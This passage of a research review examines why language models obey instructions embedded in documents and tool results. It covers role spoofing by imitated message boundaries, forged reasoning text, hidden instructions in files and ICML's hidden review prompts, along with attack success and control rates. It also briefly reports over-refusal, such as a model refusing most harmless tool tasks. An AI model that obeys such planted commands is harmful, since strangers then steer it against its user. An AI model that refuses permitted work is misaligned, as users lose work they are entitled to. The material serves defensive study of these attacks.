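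Even for those filters, the suspicious words explain only part of the rise, so something else in the prompts must also have triggered rejections. One filter rejected 53.9% of the harmless prompts when they contained the words and 23.8% when they didn't. For the filter with the headline rise, removing the words lowered the rejection rate only from 58.5% to 47.7%.

Li and colleagues also argue that the training harms performance on unfamiliar topics. But five of the six averages they cite match those from the two-question test, so these results aren't separate evidence. A model that refuses the second of two questions will score badly on any topic.

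### Content cues and structure cues

To rank a command by source, a model has to work out who wrote it. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, divide the evidence for this into two kinds. Content cues are the meaning and style of a passage. For example, a short request probably comes from a user, and a block of structured data from a tool. Structure cues are the marks around a passage that show where a message begins and who sent it. Only special tokens are reliable marks, because outsiders can imitate marks made of ordinary text.

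A model could therefore follow any of three rules, all of which work on ordinary conversations:

| Rule for identifying the speaker | Ordinary conversation | Misleading content | Misleading structure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by content | Correct | Fooled | Correct | Fooled |
| Trust anything that looks like a message boundary | Correct | Correct | Fooled | Fooled |
| Trust only special tokens | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |

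Edelman and colleagues prove that a very small model can follow the safe rule. Their construction has two layers. The first records what comes immediately before each token, and the second looks for the word that names the latest speaker. It gives the token at position j the score

score(j) = κj + β(nⱼ + rⱼ + ηfⱼ)

and draws its answer mainly from the token with the highest score. The term κj favours later tokens, and nⱼ is 1 if the token names a user or tool. The values rⱼ and fⱼ are close to 1 if the token follows a real boundary or an imitation of one. The constant η, between 0 and 1, sets how much imitations count, so the model is safe at 0 and easily fooled at 1.

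If no training message contains an imitation, fⱼ is always 0 and η doesn't affect the model's output. Every value of η then gives the same loss, so training can't favour the safe one. The same argument applied to the any-command rule and the user-only rule, but here it concerns the earlier step of identifying sources. A developer could train a model to rank sources perfectly without determining how it identifies them.

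The researchers built a test called "Who Said What" to find out which cues existing models use. They give a model a conversation, pick a few words that appear in it only once, and ask whether the message containing those words was a tool result. They compare the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" with the correct answer. In one version, the content of a passage suggests the wrong speaker, but nothing imitates a message boundary. In the other, the messages are random web text, so the content doesn't help identify the speaker and only the structure is misleading.

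All the models the researchers tested were often fooled, but by different cues. Content hardly ever misled Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, but structure did, while content misled GPT-5.4 more often than structure did. The models' answers depended on how the researchers worded the question, and the researchers used whichever structure cue worked best against each model. The comparison therefore shows that both weaknesses exist in recent commercial models, but it isn't a reliable ranking.

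### Training against one kind of cue

Edelman and colleagues tracked how these rules developed in a two-layer toy model. Its conversations consisted of random tokens, some more common in user messages and others in tool messages. The model had to continue differently after a user than after a tool, so its predictions showed whether it had classified the last speaker as a user or a tool.

Training went through simplified versions of the usual stages:

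1. In pretraining, 90% of the conversations had no boundaries at all, and 10% had boundaries written in ordinary tokens.
2. In instruction tuning, special tokens marked every boundary, and content and structure always agreed.
3. In the last stage, half of the conversations contained messages with content typical of the wrong speaker, and the model learned to respond according to the true speaker.

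After instruction tuning, the model judged by content, as in the first row of the table of rules, so misleading content fooled it but misleading structure did not. After the last stage, it behaved as in the second row. It resisted misleading content, but misleading structure now fooled it, and combining the two still worked. The model's attention, which shows which earlier tokens affect a prediction, had moved from nearby content to the latest speaker's name after any apparent boundary, real or imitated.

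The researchers averaged results over 64 training runs and got similar results with three layers, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But they had designed the toy experiment so that this could happen. Pretraining taught the model that ordinary tokens can mark boundaries, and nothing later taught it otherwise. Real models probably learn the same thing, since their pretraining data contain many transcripts and forum threads, though nobody knows how strong the effect is.

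The experiment with Qwen3.5-27B, a recent open model, is closer to practice. Edelman and colleagues trained one copy against a few kinds of misleading content and another against a few kinds of misleading structure. They tested both on examples left out of training, with a different wording of the question. The table shows how often each version identified the speaker correctly:

| Test | Original | Trained on content | Trained on structure |
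|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Unfamiliar examples of misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Structure imitating Qwen's own format | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Other misleading structure | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each copy made no errors on new examples of the kind of cue it had trained on. Training on structural cues gave no protection against misleading content, while training on content gave some protection against structural cues, but never against the imitation of Qwen's format.

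A model that had learned to trust only special tokens would have passed every test, so the copy trained on structure must have learned something narrower, perhaps that text containing an imitated boundary comes from a tool. The researchers used only a small amount of training on a question about speakers, so hierarchy training on a company's scale might teach a more general rule. They also don't report training a copy on both kinds of cue.

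### New wording and new kinds of cue

These results seem to conflict with those of hierarchy training. After training on artificial tasks, GPT-5-Mini resisted every attack in OpenAI's internal injection test, and Wallace and colleagues' model improved on kinds of attack they had left out of training. Both sets of results can be right, because the attacks were unfamiliar in different ways.

Suppose a model is trained to resist commands in emails that are written in the style of a user. If it learns to discount style, it will also resist new commands written in that style. But discounting style won't help when an email's layout makes part of it look like a separate message. If the model now relies more on layout, it may be more likely to obey a command in such an email than it was before training.

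A held-out test therefore measures how well a model generalises across whatever the testers varied. Qwen3.5-27B scored 100% on unfamiliar examples of one kind and 0% on the other, so a developer who tested only the first kind would have concluded that the training had solved the problem.

Ye and colleagues' experiments with forged reasoning show a similar contrast in behaviour. Most of the models they tested on web pages almost never followed a standard embedded command. When the page also contained text in the style of the model's own reasoning, attacks succeeded 56% to 70% of the time across all the models. The only change was the addition of this cue, which the models had probably not met in training. Those models date from 2025, and developers may since have trained against the cue, as Ye and colleagues expected.

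Hierarchy training may still teach models something about sources. The attacking model in IH-Challenge wrote its own messages, so it may have tried several kinds of cue, but OpenAI hasn't published the results for each kind. The clearest test would leave one kind of cue out of training and report the attack success rate on that kind separately. If a model resisted attacks using each kind of cue when that kind was left out, that would be much stronger evidence that it actually tracks sources.

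### Ordinary conflicts

Resistance to attacks may also fail to carry over to conflicting instructions that aren't attacks. *IHEval* measures this with 3,538 examples across nine tasks. In one task, the system message sets formatting rules for the response and the user asks for a different format. In others, the two messages contain requests for different jobs, or a tool returns text containing an instruction. Programs score how well the model follows the higher-ranked instructions.

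The benchmark's 13 models all date from 2024 or earlier. These are the average scores of six of them, with the reference score showing how they did when the same task arrived as a single message without a conflict:

| Model | Reference | With a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2-72B | 87.6 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.6 | 44.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 85.9 | 30.7 |
| Mistral Large | 87.5 | 29.4 |
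| Llama-3.1-70B | 92.3 | 14.0 |

For GPT-4o mini, which had received hierarchy training, resistance to one kind of conflicting instruction was a poor guide to resistance to others. The model scored 95.5 when users tried to extract a secret from the system message, but only 33.9 when they asked for a format that the system message ruled out. It scored 0 when someone had added an instruction to a tool's output. It was weaker at that tool task even without a conflict, scoring 59.0, but this can't explain the drop to 0.

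Geng and colleagues' *Control Illusion* (2025) also tested ordinary conflicts between system and user messages. As Laddha and colleagues describe it, wording that gave an instruction social authority, such as a senior manager's, influenced models more than the system role did. Their own results from October 2026 show that the order of instructions can still outweigh their source. When instructions from the user, a tool and a saved note conflicted in different orders, Qwen 3 models followed the later one in 69% to 89% of the responses that followed any instruction. Wang and colleagues' trained Llama had favoured the earliest text, so position can wrongly bias models towards either earlier or later text.

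Longer conversations test transfer in another way. Liu, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *IHDec*, ran the formatting tasks from *IHEval* on two trained models. One was a Llama model with segment embeddings, which mark the source's rank on every token. The other was Qwen3-8B after VerIH, a form of reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason about which instruction has priority:

| Model | Conflict, single exchange | Conflict, several exchanges |
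|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 15.1% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, segment embeddings | 26.8% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 27.7% | 25.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, VerIH | 47.6% | 51.7% |

The version with segment embeddings handled conflicts better in single exchanges but worse in longer ones. It also became worse at following instructions without a conflict, but that explains at most part of the decline, because its score on conflicts in longer exchanges also fell relative to its score without them, from 47% to 35%. In single exchanges, that share rose from 23% to 64%. VerIH's gain carried over to longer conversations, and performance without conflicts barely changed, but the trained Qwen model still failed in about half of the conflicts.

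### Using the role that the software already knows

The software around a model always has access to the source of each message. Two recent methods use this information while the model is running, to rely less on the particular conflicts or attacks that appeared in training.

IHDec, the method that gives Liu and colleagues' paper its name, compares the model's predictions with and without each role's text. If P is the model's distribution over the next token, the influence of role R is

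I(R) = JSD(P with all text, P without R's text)

where JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is a measure of how much two distributions differ. If a lower-ranked source has more influence than a higher-ranked one, the method shifts the probabilities towards tokens that the higher-ranked source makes more likely. Without any training, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score in conflicts from 23.2% to 51.4%. For Qwen3-8B, it raised the score from 26.8% to 42.8%, less than VerIH did, and lowered performance without conflicts by about five points.

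However, a text can influence a response without the model obeying any command in it. When a model summarizes an email, removing the email would change the summary far more than removing the developer's general rules. To work on tool output, the method would need a way to distinguish this useful influence from obedience to a command.

Edelman and colleagues detect attacks with a role probe, which reads the role of each part of a text from the model's activations. They trained it on conversations made of random tokens, so only the structure indicated who was speaking. The detector flags a tool output if the probe reads any part of it as having a different role. On Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, it caught more than 99% of the attacks that had fooled the model at least once in eight runs, with no false alarms on clean examples. Probes trained on real attacks did worse, even though some of their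 training attacks resembled those in the test.

That is the best evidence so far of protection that carries over to unfamiliar attacks, since the probe had seen none in training. The researchers did not test it against someone who knew about it and tried to evade it. The probe also can't catch a command that the model correctly identifies as tool output and obeys anyway.

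## Does safety training reduce obedience, or only refuse harmful commands?

Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests no matter who makes them, so it can also offer protection when a model mistakes an email for a message from its user. If a stranger's email contains an order to write a program that steals passwords, a safety-trained assistant should refuse because the program would be harmful.

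This makes attack tests harder to interpret. A model that carries out few embedded commands may be responding to their source, or it may refuse those actions whoever requests them. The first explanation predicts that the model would also ignore an ordinary embedded command, such as the one in the invoice email, while the second does not.

### What each kind of training changes

In its basic form, as Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, safety training means fine-tuning a model on harmful requests paired with refusals. For a harmful request x, the loss is

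loss = −log p(refusal | x)

Developers can also use preference training on pairs of harmless and harmful responses, as *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes. In both cases, whether the model should refuse depends on the content of the request. If every request in the data comes from a user, the training can't teach the model to treat commands from other sources differently.

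Hierarchy training varies the source of an instruction. It does this most cleanly when the same instruction appears at different privilege levels and the model should follow it at only one of them.

The table shows what an assistant should do with four kinds of command, and which training pushes it that way:

| | Command from the user | Command in a document |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless**, such as adding a meeting to a calendar | Obey (neither training should change this) | Ignore or report, unless the user has delegated the decision (hierarchy training) |
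| **Harmful**, such as writing a program that steals passwords | Refuse (safety training) | Refuse (both) |

Safety training therefore leaves a gap at the top right. Both kinds of training can also cause failures at the top left, where the model should obey. Xue and colleagues trace over-refusal to "refusal triggers", wording that accompanies harmful requests in the training data. Some of this wording is harmless in itself, so the model also learns to refuse harmless requests that contain it.

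In the left-hand column, harmfulness has a large effect. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) tested recent models on tasks that a user gave them directly. Most refused almost none of the benign tasks (0.0% for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.6% for DeepSeek 3.2), but refusal rates for harmful tasks ranged from 35.2% to 94.3%.

*Enmo Safety* (2026) reports how one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, responded to both harmful requests and embedded commands. Without any added safeguards, the model refused every item from three public collections of harmful requests but followed 8% of embedded commands. It also refused 77.8% of a set of harmless tool-using tasks, so it was not generally compliant. The result shows that a model can refuse every harmful request in a test and still obey some commands in documents. However, 8% is a poor estimate of how often this happens, because the test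 used only 25 embedded commands, run three times each, and the confidence interval runs from 0% to 18.5%.

### Unwilling for everyone

The control rate, the share of cases in which a model carries out the same command for its user, helps to separate the two explanations. Suppose a share h of the commands in a test are harmful, and the model refuses a share r of those whoever gives them. Of the commands it would carry out for its user, it obeys a share s when they appear in a document. If the model is able to do all the tasks, then

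control rate = 1 − hr

attack success rate = s(1 − hr)

The second rate divided by the first equals s. Safety training raises r, which lowers both rates but leaves their ratio unchanged. Hierarchy training lowers s, and therefore the ratio.

In a hypothetical test where 60% of the commands are harmful, one model refuses 90% of the harmful commands and follows all the others, regardless of source, so its control rate and attack success rate are both 46%. Another model refuses nothing from the user but ignores 54% of embedded commands, so its control rate is 100% and its attack success rate is also 46%. The two would look equally safe if only attack success rates were reported. If the testers replaced the harmful commands with ordinary ones, the first model's attack success rate would rise to 100%, while the second's would stay at 46%.

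A model can also have a low attack success rate because it isn't capable enough to carry out the embedded commands. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) reports results for Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, on the easiest tasks in AgentDojo. Before any extra training, the model carried out only 4.24% of the embedded commands, but this is little evidence of resistance because it also completed only about 25% of its users' tasks. Further training to follow system messages cut the attack success rate to 0.91%, and adding preference training cut it to zero. The share of users' tasks completed rose slightly, so the extra training evidently did some good.

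Hesitation has a similar effect. In the AgentDojo trials that *Render Before Reading* (2026) describes, no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 under the default prompt. The researchers found in the records that the model had often put off financial actions because some detail was missing, so they used a prompt that told it to act on the information it had. Under the default prompt, they could not have measured whether a defence reduced successful attacks, because there were none.

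Some testers avoid the problem by choosing the commands carefully. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing prompt injection, used a model to write the embedded tasks and instructed it to leave out harmful ones that other models would reject. This removes most of the effect of safety training from the score, but it also makes the test less like a harmful attack, such as an attempted theft.

### Control rates in AgentDojo

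Edelman and colleagues measured control rates for six recent commercial models. For each model, they drew at random more than 100 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's task from the part of AgentDojo that covers office work. That part contains 560 of the benchmark's 949 combinations, according to *SecOPD* (2026).

In the control runs, the user gave the model an ordinary task and, once it was done, asked for the attacker's task as well. In the attacked runs, the user asked only for the ordinary task, and a tool result contained the attacker's task, disguised as a message from the user. Some of the attacker's tasks are plainly malicious, such as passing on a security code from the user's mailbox and deleting the evidence, and a sensible assistant might refuse to do them even for its user.

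| Model | In a tool result (attack success rate) | From the user (control rate) | Ratio of the first to the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.0% | 34.8% | 63.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.2% | 65.5% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.7% | 66.6% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.8% | 49.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.2% | 46.9% | 96.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.7% | 28.6% | 103.6% |

Opus 5 has the second-lowest attack success rate in the table but ranks last on the ratio, because it carried out the attacker's tasks about as often when the commands were embedded in untrusted text as when its user gave them. Sonnet 5 obeyed far more of the embedded commands (43.2% against 29.7%), but it obeyed its user even more often. Sonnet 5 therefore distinguished somewhat between sources, while Opus 5's low rate came from doing few of these tasks for anyone.

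Although the ratio is above 100%, Edelman and colleagues doubt that Opus 5 obeys injections more than users, and they note that 100% is within the margin of error. The ratio compares two averages, so it could hide differences between tasks. The control rate of 28.6% may also reflect failed attempts as well as refusals.

A larger reservation is that Edelman and colleagues let the attacker insert any text except real special tokens. AgentDojo's software normally alters certain characters in tool results, which makes it harder for text to imitate the formatting around it. They turned this off because they wanted to study the model rather than the software's filters. Their rates are therefore not comparable with ordinary AgentDojo scores, or with the very low rates that Anthropic reports for Opus 5 on other attacks.

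The researchers repeated the test on two models with the restrictions in place. In AgentDojo's default format for tool results, GPT-5.4 still obeyed embedded commands 86.6% as often as it obeyed the user, but the attack didn't work on Opus 5. In another common format, the ratios were 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Opus 5. The restrictions helped, but a developer who changed a tool's output format could lose that protection without noticing.

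### Ordinary commands from a shared pool

To reduce the role of refusals, Edelman and colleagues built another test in which any task can be the user's in one run and the attacker's in another. Its 24 tasks cover five settings: bank accounts, documents, calendars, email and heating controls. In each task, the assistant reads something with one tool and then takes an action that depends on what it read. For example, it might read the latest email and either forward it or flag the sender.

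Every task requires an action, and no two tasks in a setting require the same one, so the testers could tell whether a model had followed the user or the tool result. Without an attack, all the models chose the right action more than 95% of the time, so a low attack success rate could not be explained by models being unable or unwilling to take the actions.

Hardly any of the rates were low enough to need explaining. GPT-5.4, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 carried out the embedded task every time, Sonnet 5 did so 98.8% of the time, and Gemini 3.5 Flash 98.5%. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had a much lower rate, 72.5%, and in AgentDojo it had obeyed third parties' commands almost as often as its user's.

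Opus 5's change from 29.7% in AgentDojo to 100% here would be expected if its low AgentDojo figure came almost entirely from unwillingness to carry out harmful commands. Opus 4.8 is harder to explain, because it obeyed strangers only 63% as often as its user in AgentDojo but showed no such caution with ordinary tasks. It may judge content and source together, becoming warier of a suspicious command when it appears in a document. The formula above leaves this out because it assumes that a model refuses harmful commands equally often from everyone. A model that judges this way would appear to respect sources in a test made of malicious commands, then fail a test made of ordinary ones.

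Of the 10,368 possible attacked cases, 3,420 (about a third) involve an attacker's task that could do real damage, such as redirecting future payments or sending a bank statement to an email address. If the models faced the same mix, Gemini 3.5 Flash must have carried out at least 95% of these, because it failed to carry out the attacker's task in only 1.5% of cases overall. Gemini 3.1 Pro's resistance is harder to interpret because it might have refused most of the potentially damaging tasks and obeyed everything else, or it might have resisted all kinds about equally.

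The two tests differ in more than harmfulness. The pool's tasks are shorter and simpler than AgentDojo's, and Claude Opus 5 wrote them. The attacker again used a strong disguise, so a rate of 100% applies to cases where a model has probably mistaken who is speaking, not necessarily to every plain command in an email.

### A sixth quiz question and 500 rejected papers

James Howard (2026) describes a very small test he ran with no disguise of this kind in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*. He made an algebra quiz with five questions and an optional challenge, then asked Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, each for a complete answer sheet. One copy of the file also contained text that a person looking at the page couldn't see. The hidden text included a sixth problem (a simple quadratic equation) and some stranger requests, such as one asking the assistant to identify itself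 and another involving a cryptographic signature.

Both assistants solved the sixth problem, and neither complied with the odder requests. Claude remarked that the problem wasn't on the printed page and said it had included the answer for completeness. Codex solved the problem on the same answer sheet where it wrote that it was treating the embedded notes to AI systems as content rather than instructions. Neither assistant added a sixth answer when given the ordinary copy of the quiz.

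All the hidden text came from the same source, so source alone can't explain why the assistants treated its parts differently. They seem to have accepted what looked like part of the job and left out what looked odd. This evidence is anecdotal, because Howard ran each assistant only once on each copy. It is also a mild case, because a user who asks for complete answers to a quiz may well want every question in the file answered.

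In a much larger case from academic publishing, the organisers of ICML, a major machine-learning conference, hid instructions in the papers they sent to referees (ICML, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, 2026). The instructions subtly influenced any review that a language model produced, which let the organisers identify referees who had used one after agreeing not to. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences’ use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), this caught hundreds of referees, and ICML rejected just under 500 papers for violations, about 2% of its submissions.

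The scheme depended on models obeying a harmless command from someone other than their user. Its attack success rate is unknown, because nobody knows how many referees used a model that ignored the instruction. But hundreds of successes in real use show that the behavior in the top right of the table also occurs outside the laboratory.

### Comparing versions of one model

There is very little direct evidence on whether safety training makes models less likely to obey harmless embedded commands. Existing tests compare different commands or different commercial models, and the commercial models differ in far more than safety training. A better test would give safety training to some copies of one model but not others, then measure how often each copy obeys these commands.

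Liou, Tang and colleagues (2026) made the closest comparison in *OI-Bench*. They added a fifth option to multiple-choice questions. Its text was unrelated to the question and used an order, a promised reward or a threat to get the model to choose it. They counted an attack as successful whenever a correct answer became a wrong one. They tested this on exam questions, on choosing a tool and on judging which of several responses was best.

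They compared Qwen3-8B with Qwen3Guard, a model of the same design with further safety training, and with two versions that they had trained to ignore the extra option:

| Version | Accuracy without the extra option | Attack success, exam questions | Attack success, choosing a tool | Attack success, judging responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 73.3% | 18.3% | 13.0% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3Guard | 63.2% | 34.1% | 37.8% | 30.8% |
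| Preference training to ignore the option | 75.1% | 15.4% | 8.7% | 12.2% |
| Reinforcement learning to ignore the option | 79.3% | 14.3% | 4.7% | 10.3% |

The safety-trained version, Qwen3Guard, did much worse than the original on all three tests, while the versions trained to resist embedded commands did better. That fits the idea that safety training teaches something other than resistance to embedded commands. But these results don't establish that safety training makes models more obedient. Qwen3Guard is built to classify text as safe or unsafe, and it was already ten points less accurate on the exam questions before any commands were embedded.

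The scoring adds to the doubt, because any wrong answer counted as a success for the attack, even if the model chose one of the original options. A model that is easily confused would score badly even if it obeyed no commands. Even a prompt telling Qwen3-8B to ignore outside directives raised the attack's success rate on the exam questions to 31.3%. The two specially trained versions also had an advantage, because they trained on the same 16 kinds of extra option used in the test, though with different questions.

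A proper experiment would need four copies of one model: one with safety training, one with hierarchy training, one with both, and one with neither. Researchers would test each copy on all four combinations in the table at the start of this section, wording the commands the same way whether they came from the user or the document. If safety training only makes models refuse harmful acts, the copy with safety training alone should obey harmless embedded commands as often as the copy with neither. If it teaches a more general caution towards untrusted text, that rate should fall while the control rate stays the same.

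### How safety training helps

Safety training can still prevent much harm. The attacks that worry companies most aim to steal passwords, empty accounts and delete files, and a model that refuses such acts will refuse some of them even when it mistakes the attacker for its user. In AgentDojo, Opus 5 seems not to have distinguished its user from a well-disguised attacker, yet about 70% of the attacks failed. More than twice as many attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, which would do two-thirds of the attacker's tasks when its user asked for them.

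The two kinds of training can also support each other. When a developer puts a safety policy in the system message, a harmful request from a lower-priority source conflicts with a higher-priority instruction. This is probably why hierarchy training also made GPT-5-Mini safer in the tests by Guo and colleagues.

Safety training only helps if the model recognises the harm, and models aren't reliably more careful when the task is sensitive. Nguyen and colleagues tested models with commands planted in files and messages, and found that security-related tasks were no safer than others overall. Attacks succeeded 49.1% and 36.5% of the time in two of the security-related tasks, compared with an average of 19.6% across the benchmark.

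### The same act for a different person

The invoice email is the hard case, because forwarding an invoice is routine office work. If a model decides only by what a command asks for, then for any command x

p(obey | x from the user) = p(obey | x from a document)

Such a model can protect the invoice from strangers only by also refusing to forward it for its user. Software installation raises the same problem, as with the build notes described earlier. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) found that assistants with wide access to a computer follow the steps in a project's installation guide without checking their purpose, and these steps can include sending private files elsewhere.

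Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested this directly in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails, each inviting a short reply, such as a confirmation that a contract had arrived. The two emails in a pair differed in one clause. One claimed that somebody had already authorised the assistant to reply, and the other made no such claim. In some runs the user asked only for a summary, so the assistant should have sent nothing. In others the user asked it to reply. The table shows how often it sent one:

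| Model | Summary only, no claim | Summary only, claimed authority | Reply requested, no claim | Reply requested, claimed authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| The same model with SecAlign training | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The last two columns are control rates, and both are close to 100%. The user's request had some effect on the original model, which replied about half as often when the user wanted only a summary. The version trained to resist injections replied nearly every time. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian call this safety training, but it is closer to what this report calls hierarchy training, because SecAlign teaches models to ignore commands in data.

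They suggest that the training taught the model to resist only text that looks like an attack. SecAlign training may also have simply made Llama readier to use its tools in general, since it completed many more AgentDojo tasks afterward. The result is harder to interpret because the system message allowed the assistant to act on requests that fitted verifiable company policy, and a polite acknowledgement does little harm. Even so, a model that sends mail 85% of the time when asked for a summary isn't doing what its user wants.

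Neither version sent anything in response to 4,300 attacks that were easier to recognise, which people had written for a public contest. When told to look out for attacks, the original flagged 89.8% of these as suspicious, while the SecAlign version flagged only 54.6%.

One way to close the gap is to define harm by what the user wants. *On Task, Off Track* (2026), a benchmark of injections that resemble the user's own task, has a model judge each attack against what the user asked for. Harmful actions include making a payment the user didn't authorise or intend and sending private data beyond what the user allowed. By this standard, forwarding the invoice to a stranger is harmful unless the user asked for it. But a model trained to refuse harm in this sense would have to know who had asked for what, so its safety training would have to teach it to track where each request came from.

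Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian doubt that any fixed rule can get this right. They draw on contextual integrity, a theory from the philosophy of privacy that judges a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information, and the terms on which it may be shared. A stranger can lie about any of these. For example, the supplier's email might claim that the user's manager had approved sending the invoice. If the claim were true, sending the invoice might be right, so an assistant that rejects all such claims will sometimes block honest requests.

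Their argument is informal, and it applies to an assistant that has only the text. An assistant that can check a company record or ask its user can do better. If the software asks for approval through a button that only the user can press, text in the email cannot give that approval.
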